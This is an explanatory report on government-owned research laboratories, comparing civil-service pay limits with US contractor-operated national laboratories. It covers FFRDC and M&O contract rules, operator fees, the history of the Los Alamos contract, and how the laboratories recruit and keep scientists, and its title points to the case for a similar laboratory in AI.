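# Government-owned laboratories as lasting technical capacity for the state, and the case for one in AI

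## Why states keep laboratories, and what civil-service rules do to them

Government-owned laboratories work mainly on the state's own problems, such as weapons, public health, energy or standards of measurement. Some employ civil servants, but many do not, because governments have found it hard to recruit and keep scientists under ordinary civil-service rules. Their staff instead work for a university, a company, or a public body with some independence from ministries. The best-known examples of this arrangement are the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos, where the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff. Interest in the arrangement has recently spread to artificial intelligence, where governments run small testing bodies and private companies hold most of the knowledge.

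### What a government needs its own scientists for

A government can buy a lot of research from universities and companies, so it needs a reason to keep its own scientists. The UK government's *Criteria for science and technology procurement decision process* (2025) lists the Ministry of Defence's reasons. The first is secrecy, since some tasks draw on material that the government will not share with industry or academia, or that a foreign partner has not agreed to let outsiders see. The ministry also keeps work in-house when the results bear directly on a policy or strategic decision for which it does not want to rely solely on outside advice, and when it must itself answer for the outcome, as with support to a tactical military decision. It accepts urgency as a reason only when outside contracts cannot meet a genuine urgent operational requirement in time.

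Other tests cover work that no market pays for. Officials ask whether any self-sustaining capability exists outside government, whether anyone could exploit the results commercially, and whether the risk of failure is too high for any business case to support the work. If they conclude that no market will pay for the work, the state has to fund the skill anyway, and they then ask how much the state gains by holding the skill itself. The ministry grades that gain as "must", "should" or "could", and work graded only "could" usually needs strong reasons to stay in government.

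Civilian departments have similar needs. British officials call their research bodies public sector research establishments. The UK government's *Guidance on assessing performance and value of Public Sector Research Establishments* (2022) includes among its examples the National Physical Laboratory, which makes measurements for businesses developing new products, the Met Office, which develops weather and climate models, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which advised on reopening parts of Salisbury after the Novichok nerve agent attack there in 2018. The government could hardly have got that advice in time by holding a competition for a consultancy contract. However, an official review in 2019 found that departments under-used these establishments and did not understand them well.

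In Britain, a government that can specify, judge and challenge the technical work it buys is called an *intelligent customer*, and regulators apply the same term to companies. *Intelligent customer capability* (2026), guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace-safety regulator, gives the example of an organisation that hires a contractor to carry out safety analyses. The organisation need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself, but it must be able to check that the contractor is qualified and the method appropriate, ask sensible questions, understand the limits of the result, and lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator. HSE ties this capability to "corporate memory", and so to staff turnover and succession.

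Being an intelligent customer, as HSE defines it, takes less than running a laboratory, and a ministry might manage it with a few well-read officials. The case for a laboratory also depends on the claim that people who stop doing technical work gradually lose the ability to judge it. *The Intelligent Customer*, a 1994 talk by two Royal Navy officers, Shiffner and Mason, warned that repeated restructuring and cuts were eroding the Ministry of Defence's expertise in a number of areas. The ministry's present criteria follow the same reasoning and require any task that is key to sustaining its ability as an intelligent customer to stay in government. Neither the talk nor the criteria measure how fast judgement fades or how much hands-on work preserves it, so the argument that an intelligent customer needs a laboratory rests on the experience of people who did the buying.

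### What ordinary civil-service employment does to a laboratory

The simplest way to get such scientists would be to hire them as civil servants. But civil-service rules are meant to ensure equal pay for equal work and appointment on merit, and both aims cause problems when suitable candidates are scarce and other employers are competing for them.

Pay is the easiest constraint to quantify. The main US federal pay scale, the General Schedule, has 15 grades with ten steps in each, and a supplement for expensive areas. The law caps base pay plus supplement at the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for the government's most senior officials. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Personnel Management, announced a 1.0% rise in the Executive Schedule, which brought the cap to $197,200 from 11 January 2026. The cap therefore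 depends on what senior officials are paid, not on what a physicist or software engineer could earn elsewhere. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's scale for the Dallas area, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), grade 15 starts at $160,836 and its last three steps all pay $197,200, so moving from the eighth step to the ninth or tenth brings no raise. Pay banding, which replaces the narrow grades with a few wide ranges, does not lift the limit by itself. In the Department of Commerce's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026), a band for the most senior staff also ends at $197,200.

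American agencies can pay somewhat more in a separate class of senior scientific and professional posts. According to Kupor, the 2026 pay range for these posts is $151,661 to $209,600, or up to $228,000 in agencies with a certified appraisal system.

Britain controls senior pay by approval, without a statutory ceiling of the American kind. The UK government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) sets three main bands from 1 April 2026:

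- £86,000 to £117,800 for deputy directors
- £105,000 to £162,500 for directors
- £135,000 to £208,100 for directors general

A department that wants to pay more than £174,000 generally needs consent from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, before it advertises the post, though the civil service's chief operating officer can give consent for salaries within the standard bands. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) says expressly that the threshold is not a cap but a trigger for scrutiny, which increases with the salary. *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval* (Markson, 2025) reports that the threshold was £150,000 until July 2025. A British department can therefore seek approval to pay a scientist more than the threshold, whereas an American department faces a legal limit at the top of the General Schedule.

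Hiring procedures also take time. British departments must normally fill posts by fair and open competition on merit, and the American competitive service works on the same principle. At the level of director and above, a British department needs prior approval from the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of appointments, for any exception. The Civil Service Commission's *January 2026 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) includes a senior science, engineering and technology post at the Ministry of Defence, filled by a 24-month secondment. The Commission counts a secondment as an exception even when the department chose the person by open competition, so a department needs the Commission's approval to borrow any expert at this level.

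Secret work adds a delay, because recruits cannot start on classified material until they have security clearance. A candidate with another offer may not wait. This constraint depends less on who the employer is than any of the others, since a contractor's staff need clearance too.

Graded pay also tends to push scientists into management. Because every grade has a maximum, promotion is the surest way to get a large rise, and higher grades mostly involve managing teams and budgets. In the British senior civil service, a move at the same level brings no increase, and a promotion normally brings no more than 10%, or the minimum of the new grade. The evidence that people respond by seeking promotion is indirect. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* describes "grade inflation", with the share of staff in grades 6 and 7, just below the senior civil service, growing from 9.7% in 2016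 to 16.7%. This may reflect departments promoting people in order to pay them more, but the figures cover all civil servants, not scientists specifically. *Pay progression for Senior Civil Servants is welcome*, a statement from the FDA, the union for senior British officials, calls pay progression for grades below the senior civil service the union's top priority, after two decades without meaningful change.

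Both governments make some provision for specialists who do not want to manage. The United States does this through its scientific and professional posts. British departments can pay a "pivotal role allowance" to keep deputy directors and directors in highly specialised jobs, but not to recruit new ones. The department has to show a genuine risk that the holder will leave, for instance because a headhunter has called, and all its allowances together should not exceed 0.5% of its senior pay bill.

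### How the war produced contractor operation

American officials ran into these limits in 1940, when they had little time to reform them. Congress authorised emergency money for munitions on 1 July, but the government's own arsenals could meet only about 5% of what planners expected a global war to require. The War Department therefore paid for new plants and owned the buildings and machinery, while manufacturers experienced in explosives or metalwork supplied the managers and workers. The companies could recruit at once because civil-service hiring rules did not apply to them, and the department could renegotiate or end a contract as needs changed. At the wartime peak, 77 ammunition plants ran on these terms.

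The Manhattan Project, the programme to build the atomic bomb, extended contractor operation to science. The University of California ran Los Alamos from its founding in 1943. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman each ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The government used contractors partly for their freedom from hiring rules and partly for industrial know-how it lacked. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made contractor operation standard for the peacetime weapons complex, while the state kept ownership of the sites and all fissile material. The Department of Energy took over the system when it was created in 1977.

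In *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for the US Congress, Gallo (2026) traces a wider group of institutions to the same years. (She includes MIT's Lincoln Laboratory among those founded during the war, but it dates from 1951 and grew out of an earlier radar laboratory at the university.) She writes that people commonly believed then, as they do now, that inflexible federal rules made scientific talent hard to recruit and keep. Contractors are exempt from many of those rules, including the restrictions on pay and hiring.

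### Four arrangements

Terms for these bodies vary a good deal between countries and even within them. The Royal Society's *The role of public and non-profit research organisations in the UK* (2020) found no general consensus on what to call them or how to classify them. Even so, four arrangements recur.

In a *government-operated laboratory* (GOGO, for government-owned, government-operated), the state owns the site and employs the staff. In a *contractor-operated laboratory* (GOCO), the state owns the site and equipment, but a contractor, the *operator*, employs the staff. An *arm's-length body* is a state-owned organisation with its own management, separate from a ministry. It is a *public-law establishment* if a statute or decree gives it legal personality, its own budget and its own staff rules. A *privately owned supplier* has its own premises and staff and sells its work to the state.

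| Arrangement | Who owns the site | Who employs the staff | Whose pay rules apply | Who bears the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-operated laboratory | The state | The state | The civil service's, unless the law grants an exception | The state |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | The state | The operator | The operator's, within the terms of its contract | Mostly the state; the operator risks its fee and the contract |
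| Arm's-length body or public-law establishment | The body or the state | Usually the body | The body's own, often within public-sector pay policy | The body's budget first, in the end usually the state |
| Privately owned supplier | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier's | The supplier's owners, unless a contract shifts the risk |

Arm's-length bodies have less freedom over pay than one might expect. In Britain, the senior executives of many such bodies are not senior civil servants, but under the UK government's pay guidance the sponsoring department is responsible for holding their pay rises to the same general principles. Markson notes that the £174,000 threshold applies to every body that the Office for National Statistics classifies as central government.

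The last column can involve very large sums. A state that owns a site for decades is also responsible for most of what goes wrong there. At Hanford, which contractors have run since 1943, the Department of Energy leads a clean-up estimated to cost $364 billion to $589 billion.

### The size of the American system

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. Federal employees run the National Energy Technology Laboratory, and contractors run the other 16. Those 16 are all *federally funded research and development centers* (FFRDCs), which a university, non-profit or company runs under a long-term agreement with a government agency, called the *sponsor*. US procurement rules reserve FFRDCs for needs that "cannot be met as effectively by existing in-house or contractor resources". An FFRDC gets privileged access to government and supplier data. In return, it must stay free of conflicts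 of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts.

The official register, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), had 41 entries in February 2026. The number peaked at 74 in 1969 and fell to about 39 by 1976. Since 1993, Congress has used each year's appropriations to bar the Defense Department from creating more. The FFRDC and GOCO categories overlap but are not the same. Only 26 of the 41 FFRDCs are research and development laboratories; ten produce studies and analysis, and five do systems engineering. The Army's contractor-run ammunition plants are GOCO sites but not FFRDCs.

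The 41 centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal year 2025, and 98.4% of it was federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. The two largest, Sandia and Los Alamos, spent $4.7 billion and $4.1 billion. Gallo puts the centres' share of all federally funded research and development at 17% in fiscal year 2024, up from 5% in 1953.

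Private competitors dispute that the centres still need so much protected work. Gallo cites the Professional Services Council, a trade association of government contractors, which holds that private firms now do systems engineering at least as well as the FFRDCs. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, an advisory committee of business people, concluded that companies could provide most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC, though it saw good reasons to keep some work there, such as conflicts of interest and deep historical knowledge. The objection is weaker for the laboratories themselves, since the Council accepts that FFRDCs maintain laboratories and test facilities beyond those of the government and its commercial contractors. An agency that relies on such a centre also needs technical staff of its own, because before establishing one it must make sure that it has the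 expertise to review the centre's performance.

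## How a contractor runs a US national laboratory

The Department of Energy pays nearly all the costs of its contractor-run laboratories and sets their missions. The contractor manages the daily work for a fee that is small relative to the laboratory's budget. A *sponsoring agreement* defines the laboratory's mission and how the relationship may end, and a *management and operating contract* (M&O contract) hires an organisation to run the site. The department normally uses the M&O contract as the sponsoring agreement too.

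### The test for a new centre

The rules for FFRDCs are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most purchasing by US agencies. The codified version, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, sets the basic test that no in-house or contractor resource could meet the need as effectively. In 2025 the FAR Council published a plain-language rewrite, *FAR Overhaul*, that keeps this test but replaces "in-house" with "Government". This arguably widens the comparison, since another agency's laboratory is a government resource even if it is not in-house for the sponsor.

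Under the rewrite, FFRDCs "must not" use their privileged access to compete with the private sector, whereas the codified text says only that the government does not intend them to. The older text remains codified until formal rule-making replaces it, but agencies can already adopt the rewrite. The Department of Energy's *PF 2025-52 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 35* (2025) instructs the department's contracting offices to follow the rewrite instead.

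An agency that wants to create an FFRDC, or to change the basic mission of an existing one, has to do the following under the new text:

- verify that existing alternatives cannot effectively meet the need
- publish a notice at least 90 days before the contract action and ask for comments, unless a law requires the action
- define the mission clearly enough to separate the centre's work from work that belongs elsewhere
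- set up controls so that the government pays only reasonable costs
- notify the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy
- obtain approval from the head of the agency

The agency must also keep its support reasonably continuous, and the centre may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation authorises it. The military departments, Homeland Security and NASA must report to Congress on the purpose of any centre that did not exist before 2 June 1986, and then wait 60 days, before they can spend money appropriated to the Defense Department on operating it.

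The test's weak point is the word "effectively". The FAR sets no measure of effectiveness and no method for comparing an FFRDC with the alternatives, so the decision depends mostly on the sponsor's judgement. A sponsor that wants a laboratory therefore also decides whether the country needs one, although the public notice gives competitors a chance to object.

### The sponsoring agreement

A sponsoring agreement can last up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. The limit is meant to force periodic reviews of an institution intended to last decades. The same rules encourage long-term relationships so that the centre can attract good staff and learn what its sponsor needs.

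The agreement must specify what happens if the relationship ends, including who owns the capital assets and who takes on the liabilities. It must also provide for any earnings the laboratory has retained and specify whether the laboratory may work for anyone besides its sponsor. If outside work is allowed, another federal agency can pay the laboratory for a project that fits its mission, provided the sponsor accepts the project. The other agency must also document that the work would not put the laboratory in direct competition with private companies.

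Before each extension the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre, whether other sources could do the work, and whether the centre has remained objective, up to date and cost-effective. The head of the agency approves the outcome. If the sponsor decides to withdraw, other agencies that use the centre get the chance to take it over. If none does, the sponsor must phase the centre out.

### The operating contract

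Only some FFRDCs are run under M&O contracts, which are also used for other establishments. The codified rules, in *Subpart 17.6* (2026), define an M&O contract as an agreement to operate, maintain or support, on the government's behalf, a research, development, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls. The establishment must be wholly or principally devoted to one or more of the agency's major programmes. Only the Department of Energy and other agencies with statutory authority can sign an M&O contract, and the agency head must authorise it personally.

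*Subpart 17.6* also lists the features that distinguish these contracts from ordinary service contracts. The work uses government facilities, is long-term and close to the agency's mission, and is at least substantially separate from the contractor's other business. The government keeps a close relationship with the contractor's staff in matters such as safety, security and cost control, and needs special protection for the orderly transfer of people and work if the contractor changes. The 2025 rewrite drops this list but keeps the substance of the definition. The Department of Energy adopted the rewritten version, effective 3 November 2025, through *PF 2026-01 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 17* (2025).

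Some functions must stay with the government. An operator may not direct federal employees, except as part of training them, or exercise police or regulatory powers beyond guarding the site. It may not determine basic government policy or take over the agency's day-to-day staff work. Los Alamos scientists can therefore advise on whether a weapon will work, but federal officials decide what to do with that advice.

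The government also has to secure "broad and continuing rights" to involve itself in the contractor's technical and managerial decisions. An ordinary supplier would resist such a clause, but it makes more sense here because the government owns the site and pays the bills.

### What the operator gives up and what it gains

An FFRDC cannot compete for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. It may answer an agency's request for information unless its sponsor forbids that. The ban on competing does not extend to the parent organisation or its other subsidiaries, so a company that helps to run a laboratory can keep selling engineering services to the government. The company must keep the laboratory organisationally separate, and the operator must disclose the laboratory's affairs to the sponsor.

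In return, the operator takes little financial risk. It does not have to build the laboratory, and it draws on federal funds as costs arise. A university gains access to instruments it could not afford, and its researchers can hold joint appointments. Running one site helps a company qualify to run others. Bechtel, an engineering firm that joined the Los Alamos contract in 2006, has also been a partner at Lawrence Livermore, the other main nuclear design laboratory, and at several weapons production sites.

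### Costs, fee and grade

According to the Department of Energy's rules in *Subpart 970.15—Contracting by Negotiation* (2024), M&O contracts are typically cost-reimbursement contracts with incentive fees. The government repays allowable costs, such as salaries, equipment and subcontracts, and pays a fee on top. Reimbursement suits research because nobody can price an uncertain project accurately in advance. It also gives the operator little reason to economise, since cutting the laboratory's costs does not by itself earn the operator more money. The incentive fee is meant to give it some of that reason.

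The department limits the fee with a set of schedules in which the maximum rises more slowly than the "fee base", the costs that count towards the fee. Officials work out this base and divide it between production, research and development, and environmental clean-up. In the production schedule in *970.1504-106 Fee schedules*, the maximum fee on a base of $1 million is $76,580, or 7.66%. On $40 million it is $1,663,974, or about 4.2%. Each extra dollar between $15 million and $25 million adds 3.71 cents to the maximum, so the maximum on $20 million of production work is about $976,000.

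The share of the available fee that the operator receives depends on a yearly evaluation. The department's fee rules for laboratories divide performance into two categories: science and technology, and support. If the operator falls below the target in either category, the whole available fee is open to reduction, so good science does not fully protect the operator from the consequences of poor safety or financial management.

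The department's Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, turns this into letter grades. The grade for science determines a percentage of the available fee, and the grade for management and operations can then reduce it. An A− in science earns 94%, and a B in management multiplies that by 95%. With $10 million available, the operator would receive 0.94 × 0.95 × $10 million, or $8.93 million. Differences between good grades cost an operator fairly little money, though they may matter more to its reputation and chances of a contract extension.

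A serious accident can cost far more. In fiscal year 2014 the operator of Los Alamos, a consortium called Los Alamos National Security (LANS), could have earned up to $63.4 million for running a laboratory with a budget of roughly $2 billion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, rated the consortium's operations and infrastructure unsatisfactory after a waste drum from Los Alamos burst at an underground repository. It paid LANS $6.25 million, just under 10% of the maximum:

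| Los Alamos, fiscal year 2014 | Amount | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|
| Available fee | $63.4 million | 100% |
| Fee paid | $6.25 million | 9.9% |
| Fee lost | $57.15 million | 90.1% |

The lost fee was less than 3% of the laboratory's budget, and the government kept reimbursing allowable costs. The consortium's owners bore the penalty, and the laboratory could continue its work.

### Extension or new competition

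The contracting officer must review an M&O contract at least once every five years. The officer mainly considers whether another operator could meaningfully improve performance or cost, but must also weigh the disruption a change would cause and whether qualified bidders are likely to appear. According to *Subpart 17.6*, the unusual nature of the work often makes it hard for the government to attract rival bids or change contractors. Few organisations can run a nuclear laboratory, and the incumbent knows the site better than any rival.

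The government commonly renews laboratory contracts. The University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC* announces a new five-year contract for Argonne National Laboratory from 1 October 2026, with the company that has held the current contract since 2006. The university's own connection with Argonne goes back to the laboratory's founding after the Manhattan Project.

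The department does open some contracts to competition. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Opens Competition for ORISE Management Contract* describes the early stage of a competition to run the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, a training and radiation-emergency body rather than a large laboratory. Oak Ridge Associated Universities has held the $1.39 billion contract since 2016, and it runs until 30 September 2027. About a year before that date, the department began the process by asking interested organisations for information. It used a similar process for the $1.83 billion Jefferson Lab contract and for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago.

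The winners of the last two competitions were companies with new names but close ties to the previous operators. SURATech, which won the Jefferson Lab contract, belongs to the same association of southeastern universities that backed the previous operator. Fermi Forward Discovery Group, which won the Fermilab contract in 2024, includes the University of Chicago and the Universities Research Association, the two partners in the company it replaced. A competition can still lead an incumbent to make new commitments or bring in new managers, but these cases are weak evidence that outsiders have a realistic chance of winning.

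### Los Alamos under three operators

Los Alamos is a better test because the government changed the type of operator there as well as the company. The University of California ran the laboratory alone for 63 years. By the end, its fee was less than $10 million a year on a budget of around $2 billion, so the government was buying the university's scientific reputation fairly cheaply.

A series of security and management scandals ended this arrangement. They included the disappearance of computer drives holding classified data, allegations of purchasing fraud, and the case of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist accused of mishandling nuclear secrets. In 2003 the Department of Energy announced that the university would have to compete for the contract for the first time. The following year the laboratory's director, Pete Nanos, shut down most of its work after a laser injured a student and two classified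 disks appeared to be missing. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed.

The university responded by partnering in LANS with Bechtel, the nuclear contractor BWX Technologies and the engineering firm Washington Group International, which URS later absorbed. The university and Bechtel each appointed three members of the board, which also had independent governors. LANS won the contract in December 2005 over a bid from the University of Texas and Lockheed Martin, and took over the laboratory on 1 June 2006. Officials hoped the university would keep up the science while the companies brought discipline to safety, security and construction.

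The fee rose to as much as $79 million a year, about 3.6% of the laboratory's $2.2 billion budget, partly to attract industrial bidders and give them something to lose. As a profit-making company, LANS also had to pay New Mexico's gross receipts tax, from which the university had been exempt. Both the fee and the tax came out of the laboratory's funding. In September 2007 the director, Michael Anastasio, warned that up to 2,500 jobs could be lost because he expected a $350 million shortfall in the next fiscal year. The forecast reflected expected budget cuts as well as the costs of the new contract.

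Staff who had been employees of a public university, with its pension scheme, became employees of a private company. They could choose either a pension designed to be broadly equivalent to the old one or a package built around a retirement savings plan. New recruits were offered only the savings-plan package. A scientist who joined in 2007 could therefore have a less secure pension than a colleague doing the same work.

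The contract allowed LANS to earn extra years through good performance, up to a total of 20, but LANS failed to do so, largely because of operational problems. In 2013 the laboratory's director paused work at the plutonium facility over weaknesses in the controls that prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction. On 14 February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the repository in southern New Mexico. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with a wheat-based cat litter, which reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. The release of radioactive material closed the repository for almost three years.

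NNSA cut the fee and took back a one-year contract extension that LANS had already earned. LANS fell short again in the following year's evaluation, and in December 2015 officials said they would open the contract to competition. The consortium stayed until the end of October 2018 while the government chose a successor.

Triad National Security, a non-profit company formed by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and, once more, the University of California, won the contract. Battelle is a non-profit research organisation that helps to run several other national laboratories. The available fee was a smaller share of the budget than under LANS. The change to a non-profit operator alarmed local governments, which depended on the tax that LANS paid. Operational problems continued under Triad, and in 2023 the department cited it over four nuclear safety events at the plutonium facility in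 2021.

This history suggests that a large fee and industrial partners are not enough to fix a troubled laboratory. LANS had tens of millions of dollars at stake each year and still failed on operations, where its industrial members were supposed to help most. It is less clear whether a non-profit would have done better, because the laboratory handles plutonium in ageing buildings and has had safety problems under all three operators. Most of the staff stayed through both changes of operator, and the University of California was involved throughout, so the new contracts replaced less of the organisation than the list of operators suggests.

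### Oak Ridge and the evidence across laboratories

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by contrast, has had the same contractor since April 2000, when UT-Battelle, a non-profit partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, replaced Lockheed Martin. The department has repeatedly extended UT-Battelle's contract, and the fee is well under 1% of the laboratory's budget. Under UT-Battelle, the laboratory completed the Spallation Neutron Source, a $1.4 billion research facility, in 2006, and installed Frontier, which in 2022 became the first publicly ranked supercomputer to pass a billion billion calculations a second. UT-Battelle also replaced much of the laboratory's old campus, and state and private money covered part of the cost.

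UT-Battelle's long tenure seems to have helped with projects of this length, since the managers who planned a facility could expect to be there when it opened. But Oak Ridge is mainly a civilian science laboratory, and a separate contractor runs the weapons plant nearby, so UT-Battelle has not faced the same combination of plutonium work and weapons deadlines as the operators of Los Alamos. Its long tenure may also be more a result of its success than a cause, because the department extends the contracts of operators it already rates highly.

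In *Reinventing Public R&D* (2001), Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner studied what happened at the Department of Energy's research centres after Congress changed the law in the 1980s to encourage laboratories to patent inventions and license them to companies. They combined data on patents and research spending with case studies of Lawrence Livermore and the Idaho laboratory, and used citations from later patents to measure quality. Patents per research dollar rose until they roughly matched the rate at American universities. Citations to the laboratories' patents did not fall as the number of patents grew, which suggests that the laboratories were not simply patenting weaker inventions.

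Jaffe and Lerner also compared types of operator and examined the effects of replacing one. These findings are much weaker evidence than the overall trend, because there were only about two dozen centres and the government did not assign operators at random. Universities tended to run laboratories with more basic science, while industrial firms more often ran sites with production or engineering work, so a difference in patenting could come from the work itself. A change of operator often brings both new managers and new contract terms, and their effects are hard to separate with so few cases. Patents are also a poor measure of much of what the state wants from these laboratories. For example, a classified assessment of an ageing warhead may be exactly what the sponsor needs but produce no patent.

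## How contractor-run laboratories pay, hire and keep scientists

A contractor-run laboratory can pay its scientists more than the civil service could, but the government limits their pay because it reimburses their wages. The Department of Energy approves the operator's pay system, the total it can spend on raises each year and the salaries of its most senior staff. Within those limits, the operator decides what each person earns.

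### Ordinary salaries

The department's acquisition rules, in *970.3102-506 Compensation for personal services*, generally leave individual pay to the operator's judgement, but the operator must follow pay policies, job classifications and salary schedules that the department has approved. The contracting officer also sets a threshold above which an individual's pay needs approval.

The operator proposes raises in an annual *compensation increase plan*, which the contracting officer has to approve. To work out how much pay should rise, the operator compares its jobs with similar ones in government-approved salary surveys. A Department of Energy (2010) memorandum describes three pools of money in the plan, for merit raises, promotions and special adjustments.

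The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) describes how that agency (NNSA) reviews planned raises at seven nuclear weapons sites, where six operators employed about 55,000 people. The sites include production plants as well as Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, so the figures cover many people who are not scientists. An operator whose planned raises are no higher than those in an industry survey can send NNSA a short plan. To go higher, it must submit a full plan with evidence such as high attrition or hard-to-fill jobs.

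If the survey shows that employers plan average raises of 4%, an operator with a $1 billion payroll could spend up to $40 million on raises with only a short plan. It could give one physicist 10% and another nothing, which a General Schedule manager has much less room to do. But laboratory pay also follows the market under this method, and an operator that has fallen behind other employers has to make a special case to catch up.

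The government can also stop raises. In December 2010 the department froze pay at its contractors, while the government was also freezing civil-service pay. The 2010 memorandum cited the administration's goal of saving money in government-funded operations. DOE Office of Science's *Reviewing and Approving Compensation Increase Plans* (2012) still included the freeze in its instructions for approving laboratories' pay plans. Contractor-run laboratories are therefore exempt from the civil-service grades, but the government can still hold down their pay.

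### Senior salaries and the reimbursement ceiling

Senior pay gets closer attention. A notice from the Department of Energy (2018) moved approval of the top laboratory official's salary from the department's senior procurement executive to the heads of its contracting offices, and abolished the application form. The University of California's contract for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory lists what counts in judging a senior salary:

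- how it compares with the salaries of more junior staff
- market data on total cash pay
- how total pay compares with the legal maximum for reimbursement

The same contract lets the laboratory's director give a temporary supplement of up to 15% of base salary to someone who takes on higher duties for a while.

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 set the legal maximum at $487,000 a year and tied it to the Employment Cost Index, an official measure of what employers pay for labour, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). Aprio, an accounting and advisory firm, gives the maximum as $619,000 for 2023, $646,000 for 2024 and $671,000 for 2025, with a further adjustment for 2026.

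The 2025 ceiling is more than three times the $197,200 cap on General Schedule pay, but it also covers bonuses, deferred pay and some employer contributions to pensions. An operator can pay a director more than the ceiling, say $800,000, but it must fund the excess from its own money, such as its fee. The final rule in the Federal Register (2016) also allows agency heads to make "narrowly targeted" exceptions. Under the law, these are meant for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills an agency needs.

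The $671,000 ceiling probably matters little to most laboratory scientists, because the market surveys limit their pay well below that level. Laboratories are at a disadvantage to industry mainly in bonuses and stock options. One operator told GAO that it could compete with private companies on base salary but could not match these extras. The gap is likely to be widest in fields such as AI, where shares make up much of what leading companies offer.

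### Benefits and slow approvals

The department also compares benefits, such as pensions, health insurance and leave. At the weapons sites, each operator compares the value of its benefits with those of at least 15 other companies, which it chooses and NNSA approves. It generally does this every two years for non-union staff and before negotiations for unionized staff. A second study compares what the benefits cost. NNSA dropped some requirements for these studies after an internal review in 2022.

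Operators need permission for changes that raise costs, set a precedent or are politically sensitive. NNSA's guidance lists more than 40 kinds of personnel action that need review or approval. When one site wanted to add paid paternity leave, officials had to consider that other sites would then ask for it.

NNSA received 39 such requests in fiscal year 2022 and aimed to decide each within 60 days, but one operator said a decision on its pay and benefits package could take three to six months. GAO could not determine how long reviews took because NNSA did not formally track them. Part of the disagreement may be about when the review begins, since operators often discuss a draft with officials before submitting the formal request. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (August 2026), the Department of Energy announced revised operating directives for all its laboratories,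 so some of these steps may have changed since.

### Students, postdocs and security clearance

Scientists commonly enter research jobs through a student internship and then a postdoctoral post. The post is a temporary research job, usually lasting two or three years, for someone who has recently finished a doctorate. It lets the laboratory judge a person's work before offering a permanent job, and it gives the scientist access to equipment that few universities have. Laboratories often pay for postdocs out of their discretionary research money.

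A laboratory can hire a postdoc permanently only if one of its programmes can fund another salary. The share of postdocs who stay therefore depends on budgets as well as on the quality of the recruits, and some who leave had always planned to move to a university.

All six operators in the 2024 audit used internships or fellowships to find future staff. One had raised the number of interns it hired permanently from under 10 a year to over 30 since 2017. Thirty people is about 1% of the staff at the smallest site in the audit, and a smaller share at the others. Hiring interns on this scale can replace only a small part of the staff who leave each year, so the laboratories also have to hire experienced people.

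Hiring above entry level is harder, because much of the work requires hands-on experience that few people outside the weapons complex have. Four of the six operators said they had few candidates for critical jobs at those levels. Some managers preferred experienced recruits because they had little time to train new ones. Operators responded by hiring more recruiters, and one built a team of about 20. Others offered help with student loans, and two used or were considering signing or retention bonuses.

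Anyone who works with nuclear weapons or their designs needs a Q clearance, which has requirements similar to those for a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government. Candidates must be US citizens, which rules out many who earn doctorates in physics and computer science at American universities. A recruit can sometimes start on unclassified work while waiting for clearance. Clearance limits hiring much less at laboratories such as Argonne and Berkeley, which do mostly unclassified research and can hire more foreign scientists.

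Between fiscal years 2018 and 2022, candidates accepted 80% to 93% of the weapons sites' job offers, and NNSA regards a rate near 80% as good. Operators said candidates declined offers because of pay and benefits, location or the time hiring took. The rate leaves out people who never applied or who withdrew before getting an offer, so it probably overstates how attractive the jobs are.

### How many people leave

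The weapons sites mostly filled their posts. The six that tracked planned staffing reached at least 93% of it in every year GAO examined, and were usually close to 100%.

The share of employees who left the weapons sites each year, including retirees, ranged from 5.3% to just over 12% between fiscal years 2018 and 2023. Retirements made up between about a quarter and more than half of departures. Attrition fell at most sites in 2020, when the pandemic made people reluctant to change jobs, and rose in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were resigning. The rates were similar to those of federal agencies, which is weaker support for contractor operation than its advocates might expect. However, the average federal employee has fewer offers from technology companies, so the comparison does not show how many of the same scientists would have left if they had been on civil-service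 pay.

Laboratory attrition looks much better when compared with industry's, but this comparison is less informative because industry's figures include seasonal and short-term workers, whom the laboratories' figures mostly leave out. Annual separations in professional and business services were 58% to 65% of the workforce in the same period. When one laboratory operator counted its temporary employees, its attrition more than doubled, to about 25%.

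NNSA let operators make an extra pay adjustment in mid-2022, and attrition fell from over 10% to around 8% in fiscal year 2023. Officials credited the adjustment. It may have helped, but attrition also fell in the rest of government and in industry that year, so some of the decline would probably have happened anyway.

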